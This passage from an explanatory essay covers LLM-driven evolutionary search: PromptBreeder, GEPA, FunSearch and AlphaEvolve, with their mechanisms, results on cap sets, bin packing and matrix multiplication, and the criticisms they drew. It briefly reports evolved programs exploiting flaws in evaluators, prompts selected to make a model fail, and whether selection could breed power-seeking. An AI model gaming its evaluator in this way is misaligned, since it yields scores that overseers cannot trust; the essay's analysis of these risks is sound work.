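These rules limit how quickly a good unit's descendants can take over. Each unit has one contest per generation and leaves at most one offspring, so a family of units can at most double in size each generation. A family that starts with one unit can have at most 32 members after five generations, so it needs at least six generations to fill all 50 places.

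Random pairing makes it slower. Once a family is common, its members often meet each other, and those contests add nothing to the family. If *k* of the 50 units belong to the family and they beat every outsider, the expected size after the next generation is

*k* + *k*(50 − *k*)/49.

Repeating this calculation gives roughly 2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 37, 47 and 50, so a takeover takes about eight generations even when the better units never lose. A run of 20 to 30 generations has time for two to four takeovers, one after another.

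Better units sometimes lose by chance. If one unit would get 84% right in the long run and another 80%, and each is scored on its own 100 questions, the better one wins only about three contests in four. If it loses its first contest, it disappears. PromptBreeder can therefore spread large improvements fairly reliably, but whether a trait that adds only a point or two spreads depends heavily on luck. A single task-prompt can spread faster than a unit because crossover also copies it into other units.

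### Results and ablations of 2023

PromptBreeder scored 83.9% on GSM8K with Google's PaLM 2-L language model. The previous best automatic method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), had scored 80.2%. OPRO uses a single elaborate mutation-prompt and scores candidates on a small fixed set of problems. Its best prompt was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", while PromptBreeder's was the word SOLUTION followed by a stray quotation mark.

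The improvement was larger on some other tests. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, PromptBreeder scored 62.2%, while APE scored 45.7% with the same model. On ETHOS, a test of recognising hate speech, PromptBreeder evolved two long prompts with definitions and criteria, which scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line prompt written by a person. The comparison is weak because a person who spent an hour on the prompt might also have added definitions and criteria.

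Fernando and colleagues then ran an ablation study, removing parts of the system one at a time. On the arithmetic tests, nearly every removal lowered the scores. Rewriting the problem description at the start gave the greatest benefit. The one exception was on GSM8K, where PromptBreeder did better when it started with a single mutation-prompt instead of random ones from the list. These runs used only 10 units and 200 evaluations, so small differences between the parts mean little.

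A separate ablation used ETHOS with the uninformative description "Solve the Problem". The full system scored 81.6%, compared with 64.6% without the Lamarckian operator. The drop makes sense because correct working was one of the few clues to the task. None of the ablations switched off the tournament, so they show which operators help but not how much selection contributes.

### What PromptBreeder selects

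A mutation-prompt isn't used to answer questions, so it has no score of its own, and its survival depends on the success of the task-prompts it produces. When a unit wins a contest, its offspring usually inherits its mutation-prompt. If that mutation-prompt keeps producing good task-prompts, the unit's descendants keep winning contests.

A mutation-prompt can help its family by suggesting good changes. It might also help by changing very little, which would protect a task-prompt that already works, much as junk code protected programs in genetic programming.

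The evidence that PromptBreeder invented better ways to mutate prompts is limited. In one GSM8K run, the most successful mutation-prompt improved a task-prompt 24% of the time, compared with about 3% for the least successful one listed. But the most successful one, "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", differs by only one letter from the researchers' own hyper-mutation prompt, so the model may have just repeated its instructions.

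Text can also survive selection without being useful. One of the best units for simple addition and subtraction had a sensible first task-prompt, but its second was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." Biologists call it hitchhiking when a useless gene spreads because it sits beside a useful one, and the million-dollar line was more likely a case of this than a sign of greed. In the few-shot version, the worked examples mattered so much that the task-prompts often drifted into nonsense. The content of an evolved prompt is therefore weak evidence of a disposition unless someone has also tested how the model behaves when it follows the prompt.

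PromptBreeder also gave prompts little opportunity to gain resources. The model could write at most 30 tokens of working and 5 tokens of answer, where a token is a word or part of one. An instruction to solve each problem five times, which helped in the earlier arithmetic example, would have hit this limit. The model had no tools, and a unit could not copy itself, since the loop did all the copying. A unit also could not change the test. Fernando and colleagues point out that PromptBreeder generates new ways of producing mutants but always uses the scoring rule it was given. These restrictions make it a clear case of the breeder scenario but a poor test of whether selection can produce a drive for power, because such a drive could not have raised a score.

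### GEPA and prompt evolution since 2025

Prompt evolution has since moved from single questions to systems that make several calls to language models and use tools. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, evolve all the prompts in such a system together. A candidate is the complete set of prompts, and the weights, the internal numbers of the language models, stay fixed. Each round works as follows:

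1. Choose a candidate and run it on a few training examples.
2. Record its reasoning, its use of tools, its scores and any comments from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. Give this record to a language model and ask it to work out what went wrong and rewrite one of the prompts.
4. Run the new version on the same examples. If it does better, add it to the archive and score it on a larger validation set.

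PromptBreeder's operators did not show the model any scores, because in early tests the model failed to understand them and copied existing prompts. GEPA's operator works from a detailed account of the parent prompt's mistakes. This makes variation much less random, and the operator might find in one step a change that blind mutation would need many generations to reach, including one that exploits a weakness in the evaluator.

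GEPA also chooses parents differently. For each validation example, it records which candidates score highest. It drops any candidate that another matches or beats on every example, then picks a parent at random from the rest, favouring those that score highest on more examples. A prompt with a poor average score can therefore still become a parent if it is the only one that solves a particular problem.

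This rule mattered much more than the choice of parents did in EvoPrompt. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA with this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts. The gain was 6.1 points when GEPA always chose the candidate with the best average score, because the search soon got stuck refining one idea.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model's weights to increase its reward. Across six tasks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score by 9.6 points and GRPO raised it by 3.7. GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100 trial runs per task, and GRPO used 24,000. GRPO did better on one task, a mathematics competition. Both models in the study were small by the standards of late 2026, so GEPA's advantage may not be the same size with current models.

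Evolved prompts can also work in models other than the one they evolved with. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had evolved with Qwen3 8B and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score rose by 9 points. The text (the replicator) can keep much of its advantage when it moves to a different model (the interactor). If an evolved prompt made a model acquisitive, replacing the model might not remove the problem.

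GEPA can also find prompts that make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that the loop selected prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The prompts still had to describe the task correctly. The winning prompt added a few irrelevant facts, including that honey never spoils, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

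Later systems evolve an agent's scaffold (the code and tools around the language model) as well as its instructions, so candidates have more to acquire than the 30 tokens of intermediate reasoning in PromptBreeder.

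## FunSearch and the evolution of short programs, 2023

A prompt's score depends partly on luck, but a computer can run a program and check its output exactly. In many mathematical problems, checking an answer is also far easier than finding one. Exact checking guards against a language model's plausible but false ideas, because a program built on one gets a low score.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", evolves a single function, a short piece of code that takes an input and returns a result. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to open problems in mathematics and a practical problem in computer science.

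### Building a cap set

FunSearch's best-known results are on the cap set problem. The problem concerns points with *n* coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points in which no three form a line, and the problem is to find the largest one.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a fixed program, the skeleton, that builds a cap set greedily. It takes the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. FunSearch evolves only the priority function, which takes a point and returns a number. Each function's score is the size of the finished cap set.

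The starting function gives every point a priority of 0, and the skeleton breaks ties by taking points in numerical order. In two dimensions there are nine points:

| Point | What the skeleton does |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Adds it |
| (0, 1) | Adds it |
| (0, 2) | Skips it, because it forms a line with (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | Adds it |
| (1, 1) | Adds it |
| (1, 2) | Skips it, because it forms a line with (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
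| (2, 0) | Skips it, because it forms a line with (0, 0) and (1, 0) |
| (2, 1) | Skips it, because it forms a line with (0, 1) and (1, 1) |
| (2, 2) | Skips it, because it forms a line with (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

The result is a cap set of four points, the largest possible in two dimensions. Any other order would also give four, so the priority function only begins to matter in three dimensions. The starting function always collects all the points made up only of 0s and 1s, because every point that contains a 2 completes a line with two of them. That gives 2ⁿ points in n dimensions, or 8 in three dimensions, where the maximum is 9, and 256 in eight.

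The skeleton skips any point that would complete a line, so a poor priority function produces a cap set that is small but valid. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, suggest that FunSearch is most useful in problems like this, where the evolved part can be imprecise because fixed code enforces the rules.

### The loop and its islands

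FunSearch divides its archive into ten "islands", populations that evolve separately. Each round works as follows:

1. Choose an island at random, then choose two of its functions, favouring those with high scores.
2. Put them in a prompt in order of score, with the worse one named priority_v0 and the better one priority_v1. Add the first line of a new function, priority_v2.
3. Have the language model write the rest of priority_v2. The model is Codey, which Google trained on code, and it writes four versions for each prompt.
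4. Run each version in the skeleton and add the valid ones to the same island.

The version numbers suggest to the model that each version should be better than the last, so they take the place of an instruction to improve the function.

The evaluator rejects functions that crash, give invalid output or exceed their limits, which for cap sets are 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. It also rejects a function that calls one of the earlier versions, since priority_v2 could otherwise run priority_v1 and get the same score. The functions run in a sandbox without internet access. Using less time or memory than the limits allow does not raise a function's score.

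Selection within an island is very strong. FunSearch groups functions with identical scores into clusters and chooses a cluster with a probability proportional to

*e*^(*s*/*T*),

where *s* is the score and *T* is a "temperature" that starts at 0.1 and falls as the island fills up. If the score is the size of one cap set, a single extra point makes a cluster at least *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen. In EvoPrompt, by contrast, the best of ten similar prompts was only slightly more likely than the worst to become a parent.

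Within a cluster, FunSearch favours shorter functions, which works against the bloat seen in genetic programming, but some unused code remains. The evolved functions in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* are between three and about 30 lines long, after the researchers deleted unused lines.

Such strong selection can trap a population on one mediocre idea, and the islands are meant to prevent this. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island. A surviving island therefore seeds one new island on average, and a good idea typically needs several resets to reach all ten. In the meantime, other islands can develop different ideas.

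### Larger cap sets

Mathematicians know the exact size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions. *X-evolve* (2025), which describes a later search system, lists the cap set sizes that FunSearch reached. The table compares them with the sizes the starting function produced.

| Dimensions | Starting function | Best evolved function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | 32 | 45 |
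| 6 | 64 | 112 |
| 7 | 128 | 236 |
| 8 | 256 | 512 |

The new result was in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known cap set had 496 points. FunSearch found one with 512, but only in 4 of 140 runs. The result is easy to check because any two points determine the third point on their line. A computer only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set.

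The researchers then studied the function and the order in which it had added the points. None of the first 128 points contained a zero, and the function gave a lot of weight to whether certain coordinates matched their mirror images at the other end of the list. The researchers used these clues to work out an explicit description of the set by hand. The set resembled a 112-point cap set in six dimensions that mathematicians had known since the 1970s.

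Mathematicians are more interested in how fast cap sets grow as dimensions are added. If *c*ₙ is the size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions, the capacity *C* is the highest value that *c*ₙ^(1/*n*) reaches or approaches as *n* varies. The four-point cap set in two dimensions shows that *C* is at least 4^(1/2) = 2. The new set of 512 points in eight dimensions did not raise the lower bound on *C*, because it gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, and the old set of 112 points in six dimensions already gave 2.196.

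To improve the capacity bound, Romera-Paredes and colleagues had FunSearch look for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. The previous bound, 2.2180, came from Fred Tyrrell's *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022). FunSearch's first large admissible set raised it to 2.2184.

The next improvement depended on researchers, who noticed that the evolved function treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the admissible set unchanged. To see the pattern more clearly, they ran FunSearch again with a slightly different score that also rewarded functions for relying less on the skeleton to throw out bad points. They then restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, which made the search space much smaller, and FunSearch found a set of 237,984 vectors that raised the bound to 2.2202.

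Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe this as the largest improvement in 20 years, which is true, but Tyrrell's was the only other one in that time. The best upper bound is about 2.755, so FunSearch closed about 0.4% of the gap between the lower and upper bounds. X-evolve has since raised the lower bound to 2.2203, and Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proved a bound above 2.2292 with a different construction.

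### Millions of attempts

These results took on the order of a million samples from the language model. One admissible set, with 3,003 vectors, took about two million. According to the supplement, repeating that experiment with an open model would take two days of computing and cost $800 to $1,400.

In the best run on this set, progress was fast at first and then slow. Davis (2024) reports in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* that the starting function fell 1,161 vectors short of the full set. The shortfall dropped to 468 after 840 calls to the model, 75 after 88,548 calls, and zero after 1,732,100 calls.

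More computing does not always improve FunSearch's results. Ellenberg and colleagues rebuilt FunSearch so that mathematicians could run it cheaply, and tried seven language models on the eight-dimensional cap set problem. Their best result was 448 points, although the function that gives 512 was already public and may have been in some models' training data. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of eight short runs that cost $4 in total beat a single long run that cost $25. They suggest the model may be too strongly influenced by its earlier functions, which appear in every prompt.

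### Packing bins

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried FunSearch on online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin before seeing the next, using as few bins as possible. Two simple, common rules are "first fit", which uses the first bin with enough room, and "best fit", which uses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that gives each bin a priority.

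Unlike a cap set, which is either valid or not, a packing rule can do well on the examples used to score it and badly on others. The researchers therefore evolved functions on 20 lists of 120 items, chose among them using 20 separate lists of 250 items, and tested the winner on a third set, standard lists of 120 to 1,000 items. They did the same with longer lists whose item sizes followed a Weibull distribution, which here is roughly bell-shaped. For these lists, they excluded functions that used the number of bins directly, because such functions might not work on lists of other lengths.

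The table shows how many more bins each rule used, in per cent, than a theoretical minimum.

| Test lists | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 120 items | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| Standard, 1,000 items | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

The evolved rules work on lists longer than those they evolved on. But *Beyond the Hype* (2025) points out that the item sizes in each test came from the same distribution as in training, so the tests could not show whether the rules work on other distributions. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found that the rules do not perform well when the distribution changes.

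Herrmann and Pallez also worked out why the rules succeed. In the standard lists no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of less than 20 can never be filled. The evolved function puts an item in a bin if that leaves a gap of at most 7, and otherwise looks for a bin that would have more than 21 left. Six of its branches rank bins that would be left with gaps between those sizes, but the function never uses those bins.

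They turned this idea into a rule with only two adjustable numbers. It did slightly better than FunSearch's functions on both kinds of list, and they could tune it on a laptop in minutes. They acknowledge that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped them. Still, their rule is good evidence that these problems were easy, and they found no earlier research on them. FunSearch's claim to have solved an established open problem is much stronger for cap sets than for bin packing.

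### Davis's criticism

Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) wrote in *FunSearch*, DeepMind's announcement, that the method had produced the first discovery made with a language model on a challenging open problem in science or mathematics. They also wrote that they would broaden it to address society's "pressing scientific and engineering challenges".

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the excitement was unwarranted and called FunSearch one of the "most niche and least promising" ways of applying AI to mathematics. FunSearch needs a problem with a fast evaluator, a score that rises gradually and a skeleton that someone has already written. The paper did not report whether the researchers had tried other problems and failed. In *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn’t a milestone in scientific discovery*, Marcus made the related point that people had to write code for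 each problem.

Davis's main objection was that FunSearch doesn't tell the language model what problem it is working on or how the skeleton will use its answer. The model receives two functions and writes a third, millions of times. Davis argued that a superhuman mathematician in the model's place would have no chance to use their abilities. He gave Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, nearly all the credit for using the symmetry.

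Davis slightly overstates how little the model is told, because the prompt can include the function's description, which mentions adding points "to the cap set". But Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree with him, writing that the model probably uses little context about the problem and is best seen as a source of varied programs with occasional interesting ideas. Anyone can check the cap set results, so their validity does not depend on the model understanding anything. The search was also partly responsible for finding the symmetry, since fewer than 1% of the full admissible sets of that kind are symmetric, yet all three runs that found a full set found a symmetric one.

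The criticism that FunSearch was too narrow has weakened. Ellenberg and colleagues applied it to two more mathematical problems, though without setting records. DeepMind later extended the method in AlphaEvolve. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) accepted that the system works on a broad enough range of problems to be a useful new tool for certain kinds of optimisation, though he still objected to the publicity.

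Davis's objection also bears on the dispute about power-seeking. A model that sees only two short functions, with no record of earlier rounds, has little opportunity to pursue a plan across the search, however capable it is. It could still write harmful code in a single function, which is one reason for the sandbox.

### What the evolved function can do

To build a cap set in eight dimensions, the skeleton calls the evolved function once for each of the 6,561 points, and each call returns a number. The functions that DeepMind published store nothing between calls and do not receive a list of the points already in the set. The bin-packing functions receive the current state of the bins, but they also store nothing between items.

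Such a function has no persistent goal. Selection is also unlikely to favor functions that acquire resources, because copying itself or holding on to spare memory would not help a function produce a larger cap set.

People can also inspect the result, within limits. The best function for the Weibull lists has four lines, one of which subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez had to run several sets of experiments to understand which bins the function chooses. But anyone who can read Python can see that it only does arithmetic on a list of numbers and has no instructions for opening files, contacting other machines or copying itself.

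## AlphaEvolve and the evolution of whole code files, 2025 to 2026

FunSearch could change one short function inside a human-written program. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change hundreds of lines spread across a program. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function | A whole code file |
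| Length of evolved code | Up to 10 to 20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many specialised chips at once |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands are enough |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The most capable available |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions only | Earlier solutions, scores, background and feedback |
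| Scores | One | Several at once |

A search that uses fewer samples can still use more computing. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating a single candidate. Evaluating a thousand such candidates would take 100,000 compute-hours, whereas a million cap set functions, each running for FunSearch's full 30 seconds, would take about 8,300.

### The parts of the system

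The user starts with a working program and adds comments to mark the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest of the program stays fixed. The starting code can be very crude, such as a function that always returns the same number, as long as the whole program runs. The user also writes the evaluator. The unit of selection is the complete set of marked blocks, which may contain several functions that have to work together.

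A component called the prompt sampler writes the request to the language model. It includes the parent program, some other successful programs from the archive, and the scores of each. Users can add equations, advice or research papers. The sampler can also vary the wording by choosing at random from alternatives that people have written. The language model can write some of the instructions itself, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate archive, much as PromptBreeder evolved its mutation-prompts. Such prompts largely address Davis's complaint that FunSearch did not tell the model what problem it was working on.

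The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly produced many candidates, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones.

The models usually reply with edits instead of a complete program. Each edit gives a passage to find in the parent program and the text to replace it with. Everything else passes to the offspring unchanged. This helps with heredity, because a complete rewrite could easily damage a long program. For very short code, users can ask for a full rewrite.

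Evaluation can happen in stages. A candidate first runs on a small test that catches faulty programs, and goes on to harder tests that take more computation only if it does well enough. For qualities that are hard to calculate, such as simplicity, a separate language model can add a grade.

The evaluator can return several scores, such as a program's speed and its accuracy. Novikov and colleagues found that using several scores often helps even when only one matters. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores tend to work in different ways, so the prompts contain more varied examples.

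The archive combines FunSearch's islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into cells by chosen features and keeps the best candidate in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features.

Suppose the only feature is length, with one cell for programs under 100 lines and another for longer ones. The scores here are invented.

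| New candidate | Length | Score | What MAP-Elites does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 lines | 0.80 | Puts it in the empty "long" cell |
| B | 40 lines | 0.70 | Puts it in the empty "short" cell |
| C | 150 lines | 0.75 | Drops it, because A is better |
| D | 60 lines | 0.72 | Replaces B with it |

D survives although it scores lower than C, which the algorithm dropped. This keeps different approaches available as parents, in case one of them later leads to something better. A trait can also persist without raising the score if it places a program in a cell with weak competition. For example, if length were one of the features, MAP-Elites would always keep some long programs, even bloated ones.

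### One candidate through the loop

The control loop has six lines of code. Novikov and colleagues illustrate it with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. One candidate goes through the loop as follows:

1. **Sample.** The archive supplies a parent program, whose network classifies 86.2% of images correctly, and another program as inspiration, which manages 79.6%.
2. **Build the prompt.** The sampler combines both programs and their scores with a request for a new idea based on expert knowledge of machine learning.
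3. **Generate.** The language model replies that the parent's network is too simple. It proposes one edit that increases the network's building blocks from three to six, and another that switches to a training method that discourages very large weights.
4. **Apply the edits.** The loop finds the two passages in the parent and replaces them, which produces the child program.
5. **Evaluate.** The evaluator trains the child's network and measures its accuracy.
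6. **Store.** The child goes into the archive with its scores, and may become a parent or an inspiration in a later round.

Many copies of these steps run at the same time, so a slow evaluation doesn't hold up the rest. The model explains its edits in plain English, but the explanation does not affect the child's score.

### From 64 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Matrix multiplication makes up much of the computation in neural networks. The standard method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices calculates each of the 16 entries in the result as a sum of four products, so it needs 16 × 4 = 64 multiplications.

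In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to save multiplications by first adding entries together. For 2 by 2 matrices, the school method needs eight multiplications and Strassen's needs seven. The top right entry of the result, for example, should be *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂. Strassen calculates two products,

*p*₁ = *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) and *p*₂ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂,

and adds them. The unwanted *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ cancels. Two products are no saving for this entry alone, but *p*₁ and *p*₂ are also useful for other entries, and seven shared products are enough for all four.

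AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications. Strassen's method uses 49, because it treats each matrix as a 2 by 2 matrix of 2 by 2 blocks and needs seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because the method can be applied recursively to blocks of a larger matrix. If a method multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with *r* multiplications, then applying it recursively through *k* levels multiplies matrices with *n* = 4ᵏ rows using *r*ᵏ multiplications. This equals *n* raised to the power log₄ *r*, so log₄ *r* determines how quickly the number of multiplications grows with *n*.

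| Method | Multiplications, 4 by 4 | Exponent | Multiplications, 4,096 by 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 64 | log₄ 64 = 3 | 68.7 billion |
| Strassen | 49 | log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807 | 13.8 billion |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792 | 12.2 billion |

At 4,096 rows, AlphaEvolve's method uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. These figures leave out additions, which also take time.

Novikov and colleagues call the result the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they do not work on blocks within blocks. In 2022, an earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, found a method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, say in a footnote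 that someone else had previously announced a result similar to AlphaEvolve's.

### How the search found the method

AlphaEvolve did not write the 48-step method directly. It evolved a program that searches for such methods.

Mathematicians can describe matrix multiplication with a tensor, here a three-dimensional table that records which products belong in which entry of the result. For 4 by 4 matrices, the table has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries. A method with 48 multiplications corresponds to writing this table as the sum of 48 simple tables, each built from three lists of 16 numbers. The search program therefore has to find 48 × 3 × 16 = 2,304 numbers that reproduce the table exactly.

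The starting program used a standard approach, choosing random numbers, measuring how far they were from reproducing the table, and adjusting them step by step to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each candidate program on several matrix sizes from several random starting points. It recorded the lowest number of multiplications the program achieved and how often it did so. Recording the frequency meant that a program could score better by being more reliable, even before any program reached a new record. The evaluator also rounded the numbers to the nearest whole or half, so that a successful method would be exact.

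The loop took 15 mutations to reach the improved search program. They added random noise, so that the search was less likely to get stuck, and a penalty that gradually pulled the numbers towards whole and half values. Another change replaced some of the numbers at random during the search. In most cases, including this one, the loop began with the simple program, but for some matrix sizes the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas.

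*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that, across all 54 combinations of matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 14 and matched it in 38, which leaves two where it fell short.

### Matrix multiplication since 2025

AlphaEvolve's 48-step method uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, even when the matrices contain only real numbers. This makes each multiplication take more computation. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found a version that uses only fractions, by applying a change of coordinates that turns one valid method into another with the same number of multiplications. They also reorganised the additions and reduced the total for large *n* × *n* matrices to about 7*n*^2.7925 operations, compared with about 2*n*³ for the school method.

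Later work has aimed to put the method to use, as the titles *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) indicate. For ordinary numbers, 48 is still the record. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) reports that the best proven lower bound is 34 and describes 400 failed attempts to find a method with 47 by training a neural network. These failures are weak evidence that no such method exists, since a different kind of search might find one.

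Theorists already knew of much lower exponents than 2.792. The methods that achieve them are useless in practice because they save work only on impossibly large matrices, but they show how fast matrix multiplication could be in principle. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the best exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*.

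AlphaEvolve contributed about 40% of that improvement. The theorists' approach turns the question into an optimisation problem, and any valid solution proves a bound on the exponent. The researchers first reformulated the problem so that they could solve a larger version, with about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000. Their own optimisation program lowered the exponent by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then evolved that program and lowered the exponent by about 0.000065 more. Each candidate ran for about five hours on one graphics processor. The researchers checked the final solution in exact arithmetic, so the bound does not depend on rounding.

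### Evolving search programs

The same indirect approach produced most of AlphaEvolve's results in mathematics. A typical problem is to find an object with some extreme property, such as the densest arrangement of shapes in a box. FunSearch evolved functions that build such an object, while AlphaEvolve more often evolves programs that search for one within a fixed time limit, such as 1,000 seconds.

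A call to a language model takes far longer than a small change to an arrangement of shapes, so a loop that called the model for every change would try very few. If the model writes a search program instead, one call can lead to millions of attempts. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) made this their standard method whenever they wanted a good object and did not need to understand how the program had found it.

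The evaluator also gives each new program the best object found so far and scores the program on the improved version it returns. Programs that make large, rough changes do best in the early rounds, but once the object is good, programs that make fine adjustments do better. A series of quite different programs may therefore produce the final object, and the last of them might do badly if it had to start from nothing.

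A program's score in AlphaEvolve depends on both its code and the object it received, which earlier programs improved, so it is harder to say what AlphaEvolve selects for. The conditions for success change during the search, a little as they did in Ray's Tierra, where programs evolved in response to one another. But AlphaEvolve's evaluator still defines improvement, and it stops each program when the time runs out. An evolved search program works towards a target for up to 1,000 seconds, which makes it somewhat more like an agent than FunSearch's priority functions were.

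### Results on open mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For many of the matches, the known result was probably already the best possible.

Most of the improvements were small. The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. On a problem about overlapping sets posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it improved the bound only in the sixth decimal place. Most of the new results were on problems suggested by the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to present them to AlphaEvolve.

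Gómez-Serrano and Tao then joined Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner in the larger study, which covers 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result on most of them and improved it on several. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. On one fairly easy problem, beating the published bound cost only a few dollars in calls to a cheap language model. The study is a better guide to AlphaEvolve's abilities than the original announcement, because it reports every problem the researchers tried, including failures.

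They also experimented with a "generalizer mode", in which a program has to build a good object of any size instead of searching for one of a particular size. It produced a new result on Kakeya sets. Take a grid of *p* × *p* × *p* points, where *p* is a prime number and lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every possible direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

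*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points. With *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. The two largest terms were already known, so the improvement is in the remainder. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved that the formula is correct, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check.

Human advice made a large difference. In a related problem on a two-dimensional grid, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets much larger than the best known ones. The researchers reran the experiment and told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it. It then found much smaller sets at once and eventually matched the known size. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

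AlphaEvolve did worst when the score did not improve gradually. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, counting touching cylinders gave the search little guidance, and a score based on the distances between them worked better. Georgiev and colleagues also found that some programs exploited flaws in the evaluator. They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results within reach of existing mathematics that nobody has had time to look for, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

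### Google's data centres, chips and models

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computer systems. One evolved function helps assign jobs to machines across all of the company's data centres. A machine can run out of processors while it still has plenty of free memory, which is then stranded because no further job can use it.

For each machine that has room for a job, the function calculates *c*, the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m*, the share of its free memory. It gives the machine the score

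−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The last two terms add up to at least 2, and reach 2 only when *c* and *m* are equal. The function therefore favours machines where the job would use processors and memory in proportion. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
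| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.88 |
| C | 16 | 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 |

C ranks first and B last. The job would take half of B's free processors but leave 56 gigabytes of memory, much of which might be stranded.

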